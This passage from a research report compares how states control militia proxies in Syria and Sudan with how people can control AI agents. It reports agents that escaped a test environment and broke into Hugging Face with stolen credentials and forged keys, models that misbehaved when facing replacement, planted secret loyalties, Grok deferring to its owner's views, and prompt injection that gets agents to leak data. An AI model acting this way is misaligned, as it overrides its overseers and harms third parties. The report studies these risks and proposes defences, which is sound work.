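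American officials wanted to help only "moderate" rebels. The law behind the Pentagon's programme required them to check recruits for links to terrorist groups or Iran and to obtain their commitment to human rights and the rule of law. Recruits also had to suspend their fight against Assad, which turned many away. This condition may have caused adverse selection, because rebels who had taken up arms to overthrow Assad would probably refuse it, while people who only wanted a rifle and cash could easily accept.

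The Americans knew little about the rebels at first, so instructors used the training as a further check on recruits. One commander recalled that the instructors pressured recruits to reveal their state of mind and expelled any who seemed extreme. Rolandsen and Selvik cite Erica Gaston's doctoral thesis, which indicates that the vetting was poor and mostly a bureaucratic requirement. They suspect that slow vetting suited officials who were unsure how many rebels they wanted to arm.

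The Pentagon had hoped to train about 5,400 fighters in the first year. In September 2015, General Lloyd Austin, the head of US Central Command, told a Senate committee that only four or five of the trainees were still fighting. The Nusra Front, al-Qaeda's affiliate in Syria, had attacked groups that received the training. Later that month, Central Command admitted that another unit had given six pickup trucks and some ammunition, about a quarter of its equipment, to a middleman for Nusra in return for safe passage. The Pentagon suspended the programme in October.

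Stricter checks for extremism might not have saved the trucks, because the unit may have been entirely loyal but too weak to refuse to give them up. A sponsor that arms a small group near a stronger enemy risks losing the weapons to that enemy even if every member of the group is loyal.

Officials also kept poor records of what they supplied. In 2020, the Pentagon's inspector general reported that they had not properly accounted for about $716 million of equipment bought for Syrian partners in 2017 and 2018. As a result, officials couldn't tell whether any of it had gone missing.

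The CIA's programme controlled supplies more tightly. At joint centres in Turkey and Jordan, intelligence officers from the United States and its partners considered requests from individual rebel commanders. A commander in southern Syria said that groups that attacked unauthorised targets lost their support, sometimes in the middle of a battle.

From 2014, a few trusted rebel groups received American TOW anti-tank missiles. One fighter told Rolandsen and Selvik that his group got ten at a time. He had to film each shot, keep the empty casing, and report the coordinates of the launcher and the target. The group got ten more only if he had recorded hits. If the fighters had sold the missiles or changed sides, the Americans would have lost at most one batch before they noticed. The Americans never gave the rebels anti-aircraft weapons, which someone might have used against airliners, but this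 left the rebels and nearby civilians vulnerable to Assad's air force.

### What control did to the rebels

The United States dealt with each group separately, so it could reward those that obeyed and drop the rest. It also tried to coordinate the other countries that were arming rebels, so that a group it had dropped couldn't easily find another sponsor. But dealing with groups separately worked against efforts to unite them. The main civilian opposition group was trying to bring scattered units under one command while the CIA delivered weapons directly to commanders it trusted. Groups competed for supplies and grew less willing to cooperate. Since Popovic found that groups split into factions defect more often, the Americans may have gained control over each group but made the rebellion as a whole less reliable.

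The rebels also lost legitimacy, because their supporters expected them to overthrow Assad and their sponsor would not give them the means. The Islamist groups seemed more determined and became more popular. With little support at home, the American-backed rebels depended even more on foreign help. After the CIA's programme ended in 2017, many Syrian fighters came under Turkey's control, and Turkey used some of them against Kurdish forces backed by the United States.

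Rolandsen and Selvik nevertheless consider the programmes moderately successful from the American point of view. By then, the US government feared an Islamist victory or the collapse of the Syrian state more than it feared Assad's survival. Weak, obedient rebels helped to avoid both, and the United States could abandon them with little harm to its own interests.

That judgement looks less convincing now. In December 2024, rebels led by an Islamist group that had grown out of Nusra overthrew Assad. The judgement was also hard to test, because whether the rebels' weakness counts as failure or success depends on whether the Americans wanted them to win. The interviews can't show what American officials wanted. Rolandsen and Selvik found the fighters through local contacts, mostly in Turkey, where some had moved after losing American support. They could speak freely about the United States but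 had reason to resent it.

### The Syrian Democratic Forces

The United States had more success with the Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF), an alliance of militias formed in October 2015 around a Kurdish group called the YPG. The Islamic State had attacked Kurdish towns, so the YPG didn't need persuading to fight it. With American weapons, training and airstrikes, the SDF captured the Islamic State's Syrian capital, Raqqa, in 2017 and its last territory in Syria in 2019.

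Shared interests don't fully explain the SDF's success, because the SDF also received far more military help than the rebels fighting Assad. But airstrikes suit a sponsor that doubts its proxy. The United States could stop them at any moment, and the SDF couldn't store them or hand them to someone else.

American and Kurdish interests overlapped only in part. The Kurds wanted to govern themselves, and many Arabs in the captured areas resented the YPG. Turkey, an American ally, regarded the YPG as part of a Kurdish insurgency inside Turkey. In October 2019, American troops pulled back from part of the Turkish border, and Turkey and the Syrian fighters it backed seized two towns from the Kurds.

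After Assad fell, the United States began working with the new government in Damascus. The SDF's commander agreed in March 2025 to merge his forces into the state, but the two sides argued over the terms. In January 2026, government forces took Raqqa and much of the SDF's other territory, and the SDF agreed to join the army. The American envoy, Tom Barrack, said the SDF's original role as the main ground force against the Islamic State had largely expired.

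In this case, the principal left the agent. The SDF had done most of what the United States wanted, so it was less useful. Other groups may learn from this to demand more in advance or keep a second sponsor, either of which would make them harder to control.

### Sudan's army and the militia that turned on it

In the 2000s, Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, armed militias known as the Janjaweed to put down a rebellion in Darfur. In 2013, he organised them into the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), partly to protect his own government. Their commander, Mohamed Hamdan Daglo, helped to overthrow him in 2019 and became deputy to the army chief, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan. Burhan said it was "utterly impossible" that the two would ever fight. About a year later, in April 2023, talks on merging the RSF into the army broke down and the two forces went to war. Some estimates put the deaths at more than 200,000.

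No enemy had to plant or bribe Daglo for this to happen, because he had become strong enough to pursue his own interests. In the militia example, a self-interested militia was worth +2, on the assumption that it would do little harm. But if there is a chance q that it will become strong enough to turn on the state and cause the same loss of 40 as a rival-controlled militia, its expected value is 2(1 − q) − 40q, which falls to zero when q is just under 5%. Officials can therefore treat self-interest as a minor problem only while the militia is too weak to threaten them.

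Sudan's army now relies on a new set of militias, according to an AFP report that Africanews carried in July 2026. The three strongest are the Joint Forces, made up of former rebels from Darfur; the Sudan Shield Forces, who used to fight for the RSF; and Baraa ibn Malek, an Islamist brigade with links to Iran. All have artillery, anti-aircraft missiles and drones. After recapturing the capital in 2025, Burhan ordered armed groups to leave it, but they are still there. His deputies have said that the militias must join the army, but none seems to be in a hurry to do so.

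The Sudanese analyst Kholood Khair considers Abu Aqla Kaykal, the leader of the Sudan Shield Forces, the most dangerous. He conquered the state of Al-Jazira for the RSF, changed sides in 2024, and now controls the state for himself. His defection hurt the RSF, which may suggest loyalty to the army, but it also showed that he was willing to abandon a sponsor. Analysts fear that Burhan is building him up as a counterweight to a leader of the Joint Forces.

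Burhan's approach resembles the American one in Syria, where competition between groups made each easier to control. Unlike the United States, which could leave Syria, Burhan has to live in the same country as his proxies. AFP's sources were mostly anonymous civilians, along with an analyst and a diplomat, and what they fear may not happen. The army may also have no better option while it is fighting the RSF.

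### Why a weak state might arm a future rival

Governments sometimes arm a group even though they know it may later challenge them. *Snakes in the Backyard*, a working paper by Satpute (2026), uses a model to explain why this can be rational. Suppose a government controls 60% of a country's wealth and an opponent controls the other 40%. If a strong government attacks with its own army, it always wins the opponent's share. A weak government wins only 20% of the time, so its average gain is 8% of the country's wealth.

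Either government could instead send a proxy, which wins 60% of the time and keeps a quarter of what it captures. After a victory, the proxy may challenge the government for power. The public backs whichever side it thinks is stronger, so if it believes the government is weak, the proxy takes everything.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a victorious proxy will mount a challenge, and that fighting costs the government the same whichever method it uses. A government that the public believes to be weak can then expect to gain

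0.6 × (0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 60) = 12.6

by sending the proxy. This is better than the 8 that a weak government would gain with its own army, but much worse than the 40 that a strong one would gain. Strong governments therefore fight for themselves and weak ones use proxies. With these figures, a weak government should accept the risk unless the chance of a challenge after victory is above about 18.5%. It could reduce that chance by letting the proxy keep more of what it captures, since the proxy would then have more to lose.

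In the outcome just described, the weak government sends the proxy because the proxy is more likely to win. Satpute presents the model as a theory about hiding weakness, in which the public learns that the government is weak if its army fails, but learns only about the proxy if the proxy fails. Yet using a proxy hides nothing in this outcome, because the public knows that only weak governments use them. The model also includes no political penalty for a failed attack by the government's own army. What the public has learned matters only later, when it helps the proxy take power.

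The model could still explain some of what happened in Sudan. Satpute gives the Janjaweed as an example, and the failed talks over merging the RSF into the army may have reduced what Daglo could expect to keep by staying loyal. But the public didn't choose between him and Burhan, and Satpute doesn't test the model against data.

### Choosing proxies or giving them reasons to obey

A sponsor can look for a proxy that already shares its aims, or it can give a less suitable one reasons to obey. The economist Eli Berman and the political scientist David Lake argue for incentives in their edited book *Proxy Wars* (2019). They agree that shared interests are "of paramount importance" (quoted in Karlén and Rauta), but argue that a sponsor can often get cooperation from a proxy with different aims if rewards and punishments depend on what the proxy does.

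Suppose a proxy would gain 6 by ignoring an order. Its sponsor would notice three times out of four and would then cut off aid worth 10. The proxy would lose 7.5 on average by disobeying, so it obeys. If another sponsor would replace half the aid, the proxy would lose only 3.75 on average and would ignore the order.

On this view, the Americans failed to influence Pakistan because they paid for its help in general, not for arming the groups the Americans preferred. They also needed Pakistan too much to threaten it convincingly. In Syria, they could replace one rebel group with another, and groups chose their targets with that in mind.

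People who think selection matters more can point to Zaire and the SDF, which needed less pressure because they already wanted much of what the United States wanted. Rewards could persuade Syrian rebels to hold back from a target, but few to postpone fighting Assad. Shared goals may not last, though. Kabila and Rwanda shared an enemy only until Kabila won, and Daglo fought for Sudan's government for years before he turned against the army.

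In my view, selection probably matters most when the sponsor can't see what the proxy is doing or needs it too much to cut it off. Incentives can do more when the proxy depends on supplies that the sponsor can stop. Neither helps much once the proxy is strong enough to take what it wants.

A larger set of cases might not settle the argument, because sponsors don't choose proxies or methods of control at random. Suppose that without close supervision, groups that sponsors trust betray them 10% of the time and groups they distrust do so 40% of the time, and that supervision halves the risk. If sponsors supervise only the groups they distrust, 20% of supervised groups will betray them, compared with 10% of the others. Supervision will look harmful even though it halved the betrayal rate among the supervised groups. Heinkelmann-Wild and Mehrl tried to correct for how sponsors choose which groups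 to support, but they studied how sponsors exercise control, not whether it works.

Secrecy makes the comparison even harder. Officials may hide a betrayal to avoid embarrassment, or hide a success so they can use the same method again. Researchers therefore can't assume that the known cases are typical, or tell whether those cases make proxies look better or worse than they are.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as success and when to judge it. American support for the Afghan rebels looked much better in 1989 than in 2001, and Rwanda's support for Kabila looked like a great success on the day he took power. A sponsor could make its programmes easier to judge by writing down beforehand what it wants the proxy to achieve, by when, and what would lead it to end its support.

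## Can anyone tell whom an AI system serves?

Suppose the officials who deal with the militia hand part of the work to an AI system. It reads the commander's reports, compares them with other intelligence and drafts replies, and it needs the list of informants to do this. The officials now rely on a second agent whose controller they can't observe. Someone may have built the system to favour the enemy. Even if nobody did, the enemy could redirect it by hiding instructions in something it reads. When the system writes to an allied government, that government also has to work out whom the system serves.

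Different people hold different parts of the evidence. The developer's training records could expose a built-in bias, and the office's logs could expose a hidden instruction. The ally may have no evidence except the message.

### Loyalties that someone planted

A *secret loyalty* is an undisclosed disposition deliberately put into an AI system to advance a particular actor's interests. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, argue that technical researchers have neglected this danger. The favoured actor might be a hostile state or an executive at the company that built the model. Kwon and colleagues call this actor the principal, but this report uses the term hidden controller.

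Secret loyalties can differ in how broadly they activate and how broadly the model acts on them. A narrow loyalty might activate only when a certain password appears, while a broad one would make the model look for chances to help its controller in every task. Once the loyalty is active, the model might always do the same thing, such as leaving a particular flaw in a program, or it might choose whatever would help its controller most.

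An assistant that drops every mention of one bridge from its summaries is narrow on both dimensions. The officials could test it for months without mentioning the bridge, but it can only do harm involving that bridge. An assistant that reads everything with the enemy's interests in mind is broad on both. The officials have more chances to catch it, but it could also behave well until the stakes were high, like the patient enemy in Sobel's model. It could then harm anything it has access to.

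So far, researchers have built only narrow secret loyalties into models, and Kwon and colleagues treat it as an open question whether current methods could produce a broad one. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that auditors who could only question a model and read its answers seldom detected a narrow loyalty, even when they knew whom the model favoured.

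Kwon and colleagues propose five lines of research. The first is to build models with known loyalties, and the second is to test existing detection methods on them. The third is to find out which ways of planting a loyalty are practical. The fourth is to protect the systems that monitor AI models, since an attacker who can tamper with a model may be able to tamper with its monitor. The fifth is to find ways to detect a loyalty in a finished model and remove it without knowing what activates it. Attackers could also learn from some of this work, so researchers will have to be careful about what they publish.

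### The chatbot that looked up its owner's opinions

Kwon and colleagues also cite Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released to the public in July 2025. The model consulted Musk's views before answering some political questions.

Two days after Grok 4's release, the programmer Simon Willison asked it whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and told it to answer in one word (*Grok*, 2025). The model displayed an outline of its reasoning, which included a search for Musk's own posts on the subject, and then answered "Israel". *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (MacRumors, 2025) reports that the data scientist Jeremy Howard found that 54 of the 64 citations in a reply on the same conflict referred to Musk's views, and that TechCrunch saw the same pattern on other controversial topics. *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for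 some answers* (AFP, 2025) confirmed the behaviour with a question about colonising Mars.

Grok didn't search for Musk's views every time. Willison mentions a user whose Grok looked up its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, he got a long comparison of the arguments on each side. A question about the best type of mango produced no search for Musk's opinion, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

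Grok's *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a company gives a model before any conversation, didn't mention Musk. It included an instruction to look for sources representing all sides of a controversy. Willison guessed that Grok had picked up that xAI built it and Musk owned xAI, and therefore consulted Musk's views when someone asked for its opinion. xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July. The company added an instruction not to base answers on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

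Grok's deference was a secret loyalty only if someone put it there on purpose, and nobody has produced evidence of that. xAI had reason to prefer an innocent explanation, but Willison had already reached that explanation by testing the model himself. Anyone planting a loyalty would also have had good reason to keep the searches out of the visible reasoning, where users could read them and noticed the deference within days. If it had only affected which arguments Grok put first, users would have needed many careful comparisons to find it.

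### Planted loyalties and accidental goals

A model can favour someone even if nobody meant it to. The essay *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* distinguishes the origin of a hidden motive from its content, and gives an example of each combination.

| | Loyalty to someone | Some other goal |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | An employee tampers with training data so that the model favours him | An extremist adds material to training data to spread an ideology |
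| Accidental | A badly designed training reward leads the model to favour the chief executive | The model develops a drive to preserve itself |

The essay suggests that defenders have several advantages against a planted loyalty that they lack against an accidental goal. To plant a loyalty, an attacker has to get at the training data, the model or the people who handle them. The developer can restrict that access and keep records of it, so even a successful attack may leave traces, whereas an accidental goal arises without an intruder to detect.

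Attackers may also fear getting caught. *AI Integrity* (2026) lists who might tamper with a model and what each would risk. A state could break into the company's network, recruit an employee or compromise a supplier, and would risk diplomatic damage and sanctions. An employee acting alone already has access but could go to prison. Terrorist groups would mostly be limited to poisoning public datasets. A misaligned AI system working inside the company, with the same access as an employee, would risk retraining or decommissioning, though it's hard to know whether that would deter it.

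Auditors who suspect that a model is secretly loyal to someone can narrow their search by listing the people and governments who might want to control it, then testing whether it treats any of them differently. If the model takes orders from its controller, it must have some way to recognise that controller, so auditors could pretend to be the controller and watch what the model does. The attacker also has to produce exactly the loyalty he wants. If training goes slightly wrong, the model may serve neither him nor the developer.

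Buyers of AI systems can also compare models from several developers, because someone who has corrupted one company's model probably hasn't corrupted its competitors'. Officials, for example, could give each model the same reports and investigate when their conclusions differ. This check would fail against a state that had corrupted all the developers' models, much as Germany's comparisons of its spies failed because MI5 controlled nearly all of them. It would also miss a loyalty that stayed inactive during the comparison.

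The essay acknowledges that the attacker also has advantages. He can learn which tests the auditors use and adjust the model until it passes them. A competent attacker would have prepared it for the obvious tests, including an auditor who claims to be the controller. A list of suspects helps only if the real controller is on it, and a long list produces false alarms, as the polygraph does. With 500 names and a false-alarm rate of 1%, about five innocent people would come under suspicion. Accidental loyalties also make the results harder to interpret. If models often end up favouring the people who run the company, a planted loyalty to the chief executive will look accidental too.

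A planted loyalty is probably easier to find than an accidental goal, which could be almost anything. But the developer has most of the advantages in looking for one. The officials who buy the system can't search the developer's records, so they have to trust the developer's account of what it found there.

### How well auditors do

In some experiments, researchers plant a hidden behaviour in a model and others try to find it. The results give some idea of how much access matters. The best-known experiment is reported in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025). The essay on secret loyalties cites it as evidence that tampering leaves traces, because the auditors identified the model's hidden goal after finding the training data that had implanted it. An outside customer would not normally see that data.

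Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) later tested auditing on a much larger scale in *AuditBench*. They made 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, opposing AI regulation or favouring a particular country. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. The auditor, another AI system called Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model at length and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

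| What the AI auditor could use | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation and summaries of earlier automated tests | 30.9% |
| Conversation and a tool that pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Conversation and a helper model that tries many varied openings for the model to continue | 58.0% |

Surprisingly, some extra tools made the auditor worse. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could turn up good evidence and still not help, because the auditor used the tool too little, couldn't separate the evidence from noise, or failed to draw the right conclusion. With summaries of the earlier automated tests, the auditor recognised models that defer too readily to users in 41 of 64 attempts, up from 17, but it recognised models with a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60.

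How the researchers had planted a behaviour affected detection more than most of the tools did. Some models had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, and others from example conversations. The best tool raised the success rate to more than 80% on the models trained on documents. It helped much less on those trained on conversations, and its advantage largely disappeared when the researchers had trained them more effectively not to confess. An attacker would presumably choose whichever method was harder to detect.

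These percentages come from a test that favored the auditor, which had ten guesses and knew that every model was hiding something. Officials who audit a real system wouldn't know whether it was hiding anything, so they would also need to know how often the auditor accuses a model with nothing to hide, which the experiment doesn't show. The models were also playing a fictional product, and both they and the auditor are much less capable than today's best systems. Newer auditors should therefore find more, although the models they examine may also be better at hiding things.

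### Redirecting a system while it works

An enemy without access to a model's training may still be able to redirect the model by getting it to read text that contains instructions, an attack security researchers call *prompt injection*. A language model receives its instructions and the documents it is working on as one long stretch of text. Developers train models to give more weight to the operator and the user than to a document, but this is a learned tendency, and clever wording can sometimes overcome it. The enemy might, for example, add a line to a letter telling whoever summarises it to include the names of all informants in the valley. A clerk would find the line alarming, but an AI system may follow it.

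Vetting the model beforehand can't rule this out, because a model with no loyalty to the enemy may still follow the enemy's instruction. The enemy then controls the model for as long as the instruction has an effect. The officials may have exposed the system to the enemy themselves, by asking it to read mail from strangers or pages on the open web.

An AI system that rarely follows hostile instructions can still be redirected if it receives enough of them. Suppose, for illustration, that it reads 500 documents a day, one in 10,000 contains a hostile instruction, and the system follows 2% of those instructions. The chance of a successful redirection is about one in 1,000 each day, but 22% over 250 working days. An enemy who targets the office can raise the chance by sending more hostile instructions. If each attempt were independent, 100 hostile letters would have an 87% chance of at least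 one success.

The officials can limit the harm without knowing the success rate. They could let one system read outside mail but not the informants' names, and let another see the names but read only what the officials write. They could also require a person to approve anything that leaves the office. Each measure makes the systems less useful, because the officials wanted them partly so that nobody would have to read everything.

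Text that changes what an agent does may also come from other agents. In May 2026, an AI agent in training at OpenAI needed a file it couldn't reach. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, the agent left a note in Artifactory, a shared store of software packages, asking any other agent to upload the file. Other agents found the notes there and added their own, and the store became a message board that nobody at OpenAI had planned.

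Two months later, OpenAI agents broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face. The causes OpenAI lists include impossible tasks, the agents' persistence, and messages from some agents that led others to deviate from their goal. The agents that wrote these messages had no authority over the agents that read them, but influenced them anyway. This differs from the usual form of prompt injection, in which the messages come from an outsider. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found a stored key and some code that the earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access.

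### Whose agents attacked Hugging Face?

Hugging Face hosts other people's AI models and datasets. When it found the intruders in July 2026, it had to answer the ally's question of whose agents they were, and the answer took about a week to emerge.

| July 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | – | Its agents reach the internet and find Hugging Face users' credentials |
| 11–13 | Agents break into its systems | – |
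| 16 | Announces the intrusion without knowing which model was behind it | – |
| 17 | – | Asks, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 19 | – | Receives an alert about its own agents but sees no connection |
| 20 | Confirms that it has already replaced credentials that OpenAI found | Concludes that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 | – | Announces this publicly |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described a campaign that an autonomous AI system had run from beginning to end. Investigators used another AI model to reconstruct what had happened from more than 17,000 recorded events, but they couldn't tell which model had powered the agents. They suggested it was either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or a freely downloadable model without safeguards. Both explanations assumed that an attacker was directing the agents.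 On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that AI agents were responsible but still could not identify whose they were.

The agents were OpenAI models taking a test. OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well the models could attack software, and had switched off some of their safeguards to see their full abilities. The agents escaped from the test environment and went looking for the answers. OpenAI's announcement of 21 July 2026 said the agents had guessed that Hugging Face might have the answers.

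Hugging Face had one clue to this motive. Its co-founder Thomas Wolf told the Wall Street Journal that the intruder had browsed cybersecurity datasets instead of looking for anything a human attacker could sell, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. A thief or a foreign intelligence service would probably have been interested in other things. But the browsing suggested only that someone was testing a model or wanted to improve one, and it didn't identify the company.

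A better clue was the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server, which Hugging Face's investigation had found by 20 July (OpenAI's report doesn't give the exact date). The name wouldn't have been enough on its own, because someone could have broken into OpenAI and used the server as a relay. The agents had done this to others. They used Hugging Face users' credentials, stored material in the account of another company's customer, and launched part of the attack from an application hosted by a third company. An investigator who traced the attack only to one of these would have blamed someone innocent.

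OpenAI had the missing information but didn't connect it to the Hugging Face intrusion until 20 July. On 27 June, its staff had traced strange activity on its network to an ExploitGym test and decided they didn't need to stop the test. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it did so as a possible victim, asking about its own data. Three days later, staff investigating the new alert found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its intruder had taken them.

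The two companies identified the agents by comparing records that neither could see alone, and this happened because OpenAI got in touch. A hostile state, or a company that wanted to hide its role, would have kept quiet. Their victims might have had only the clues Hugging Face had on 16 July.

The account of how OpenAI traced the agents comes mostly from OpenAI. The company asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so their review doesn't cover the days when the tracing took place. But OpenAI also hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its key findings, and OpenAI had little reason to invent a story in which it was at fault.

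A mistaken answer could have done a lot of damage. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) asks readers to imagine that the model had come from a Chinese company. He thinks this would have caused an international crisis. Between 16 and 21 July, nothing Hugging Face had published ruled out a Chinese origin.

Finding out where an agent comes from doesn't always establish whose interests it is following. OpenAI built and ran the agents in the Hugging Face incident, so it is responsible for them. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of the tasks it had given them. Nobody has found a hidden controller. When OpenAI's restrictions conflicted with finding the answers, the agents pursued the answers, so OpenAI was not controlling them either.

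### Proof of identity

Hugging Face could have called OpenAI on the first day if the agents had carried identification. An *agent identifier* would give each running agent its own label, linked to a record of who operates it and whom to contact if it causes trouble. *Authenticated delegation* adds proof of what the agent may do on someone's behalf.

Suppose the officials want their AI agent to ask an ally for weather reports. They write a short permission that names the agent, limits it to weather reports and expires on Friday. They sign it with the state's secret digital key. The agent sends the permission with its request and proves that it holds the named agent's own separate key. The ally checks the signature with the state's published key, then checks that the request is within the limits and the permission is still valid. If the agent misbehaves, the ally knows whom to contact, and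 the officials can cancel the permission.

The Hugging Face incident showed several ways such a scheme can fail. OpenAI had given many of its agents the same credential for Artifactory, so the credential couldn't be used to tell them apart. In June, an agent sent the server a forged administrator's pass, and because of a flaw the server returned a genuine one. Agents later stole the key used to sign these passes and made their own. They could then forge signatures, which the signed-message solution to the Byzantine generals problem assumes nobody can do.

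The agents also used genuine credentials that people had accidentally exposed online. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that these credentials enabled much of what the agents did after gaining initial access. It recommends giving each credential as little access as possible, making it expire quickly, and watching for machine accounts that behave strangely.

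An agent trying to avoid notice won't present its identifier if it can use a person's password instead. Identifiers would therefore do little to stop intruders unless websites restricted visitors without one, which would also inconvenience people with honest reasons to stay anonymous.

Proof of identity could be more useful to those who want others to recognise them. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the analysis because they couldn't distinguish a company investigating an attack from an attacker. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders wider access to its models' cybersecurity abilities. Proof of identity would have solved the problem on the first day, but only if someone had already decided to trust Hugging Face.

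A signed permission wouldn't tell the ally whether the officials' AI system is loyal. A system with a secret loyalty would present the same valid permission as an honest one, and so would a system redirected by a hostile letter it had just read. The signature proves that the state authorised the agent, but the state may be wrong about the agent's loyalty. The ally's main protection is that the permission covers only weather reports, so the ally can refuse to hand over anything else, whoever controls the agent. The expiry date helps if the enemy has redirected the agent for a few days, but it helps much less against a planted loyalty, which will still be there when the officials renew the permission on Friday.

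## Which lessons from human proxies hold for AI agents?

The officials are in much the same position with their AI system as with the militia, because they can't see whom it serves and it could do them serious harm. The break-even calculation still applies, since it uses only probabilities and stakes. But other results assume that the agent is human, and so wants money, differs from the next recruit and remembers being questioned.

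*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) argues that the economic theory carries over well to systems in which one AI agent divides a job among several others and combines their results. The supervising agent has a principal's usual problems. Each of the other agents works from text that the supervisor hasn't read, and may report an explanation written afterwards instead of its actual reasoning. The supervisor also can't determine an agent's aims from its parameters, the numbers that determine a model's answers. If those aims differ from the supervisor's, the supervisor faces both hidden types and hidden actions.

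Rauba and colleagues think such differences are no longer speculative. They cite simulations by Lynch and colleagues (2025) in which models from several developers misbehaved when they learned they were about to be replaced, or when the company using them took a new direction that conflicted with the goal it had given them.

Principal-agent theory describes what each party knows and wants, so it should apply whether the agent is a person or a program. Concealing a failed step harms the supervisor equally in both cases. The economists' remedies are harder to transfer, because most of them work by giving the agent an incentive to do what the supervisor wants.

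### Pay, punishment and bribes

Rauba and colleagues illustrate the standard remedy with a gold mine whose owner can't see how hard the miner works. A good find is worth $2,000 and a poor one $500. Hard work raises the chance of a good find from one third to two thirds. Without a bonus, the miner doesn't work hard, and the owner's expected profit is $1,000. With a $100 bonus for a good find, hard work raises the miner's expected pay by about $33. If that is enough to make up for the effort, the owner's expected profit rises to about $1,433.

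The bonus works because the miner wants money. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) argues that an AI agent has no such self-interest by default, so pay won't motivate it and fines, prison and disgrace won't deter it. The principal can still dismiss the agent, but that is disruptive if a lot depends on it, and a capable agent might resist being shut down.

*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives an example of how the law treats human agents. If you authorise someone to spend up to $100 on a delivery and he spends $150, he may owe you the other $50, whereas a program has no money to repay you with.

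A developer could try to build an AI agent that cares about its own money. Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who points out that this would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to solve. It would be like a state making a loyal militia self-interested so that it could pay the militia to behave. An agent built to value its own freedom would also have a reason to resist being shut down.

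Salib and Goldstein (2026) take nearly the opposite view and propose giving AI systems the right to hold property and make contracts. They argue that under current law, humans and AI systems with their own goals would be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling the other. Suppose peace is worth 3 to each side, attacking a peaceful opponent 4, mutual attack 1, and being attacked without responding 0. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If trade made peace worth 5, neither side would gain by attacking a peaceful opponent, though each would still attack if it expected the other to.

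Kolt considers whether to give AI agents interests they don't have, while Salib and Goldstein start from systems that already have some. If the simulations with threatened models are a guide, we can't rule out that such systems exist. But property rights would do little about a secret loyalty, because a model that serves the enemy has no use for a better contract with the state.

Developers reward models during training, which changes how the models behave afterwards. This is more like forming a recruit's character than paying him, and the officials who buy the finished system can't do it themselves. They can put pressure on the developer, which has money and a reputation to lose. In Hardin's account of trust, someone looks after your interests to keep the relationship going, so the account fits the developer better than the model.

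In Ho's model of spies, the enemy had to outbid the employer. An AI agent that doesn't want money can't be bribed, but the enemy may only need to send it the right message. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* (Cheong, Hua and colleagues) describes a case from Shapira and colleagues (2026) in which an agent disclosed 124 emails, containing bank details and medical records, after someone other than its owner said the request was urgent.

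This weakens one of the earlier arguments for limiting exposure. Giving the militia less access reduced both the damage it could do and the price the enemy would pay for its commander. If the enemy can redirect an AI system for almost nothing, cutting its possible gain from 50 to 5 won't discourage an attempt. Limiting access still reduces the damage by the same amount, so the officials should do it anyway.

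### Watching the agent

Kolt is also doubtful about monitoring. A person can't keep up with an agent that takes thousands of actions an hour, and may not be able to judge work that the agent does better than people can. Human supervision at every step would remove most of the reason for using the agent. Other AI agents could monitor it, but they could have the same faults.

Monitoring can cancel out the savings from using an AI agent. Suppose an AI system drafts a report for 1 unit of money and a trusted clerk drafts one for 20. If an officer has to check every AI draft at a cost of 25, each draft costs 26 in total, but if checking one in ten is enough, the average falls to 3.5. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) notes more generally that human workers may be cheaper for high-consequence tasks because of the cost of rigorous monitoring.

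Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, reply that software doesn't need the same discipline as people. They use agency law as a list of harms, then look for ways to prevent those harms in the software. Online, an AI agent usually acts through an API, a set of requests that another program will accept. For example, a pizzeria's server could refuse any order for a thousand pizzas, regardless of the agent's goals or how badly it had misunderstood its user.

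This answers much of Kolt's objection, because the limit works without motivating the agent, just as delivering ammunition monthly limits what the militia can do. But somebody has to set the limits correctly, and the agent mustn't be able to get around them. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face got in partly by using other people's credentials, which the servers accepted as genuine.

Kolt adds that many failures of AI agents come from incompetence rather than bad motives. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping agent that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 including fees. Better training would help with such mistakes but, as with the militia, would be the wrong remedy for an agent that serves a rival.

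### Fifty recruits and fifty copies

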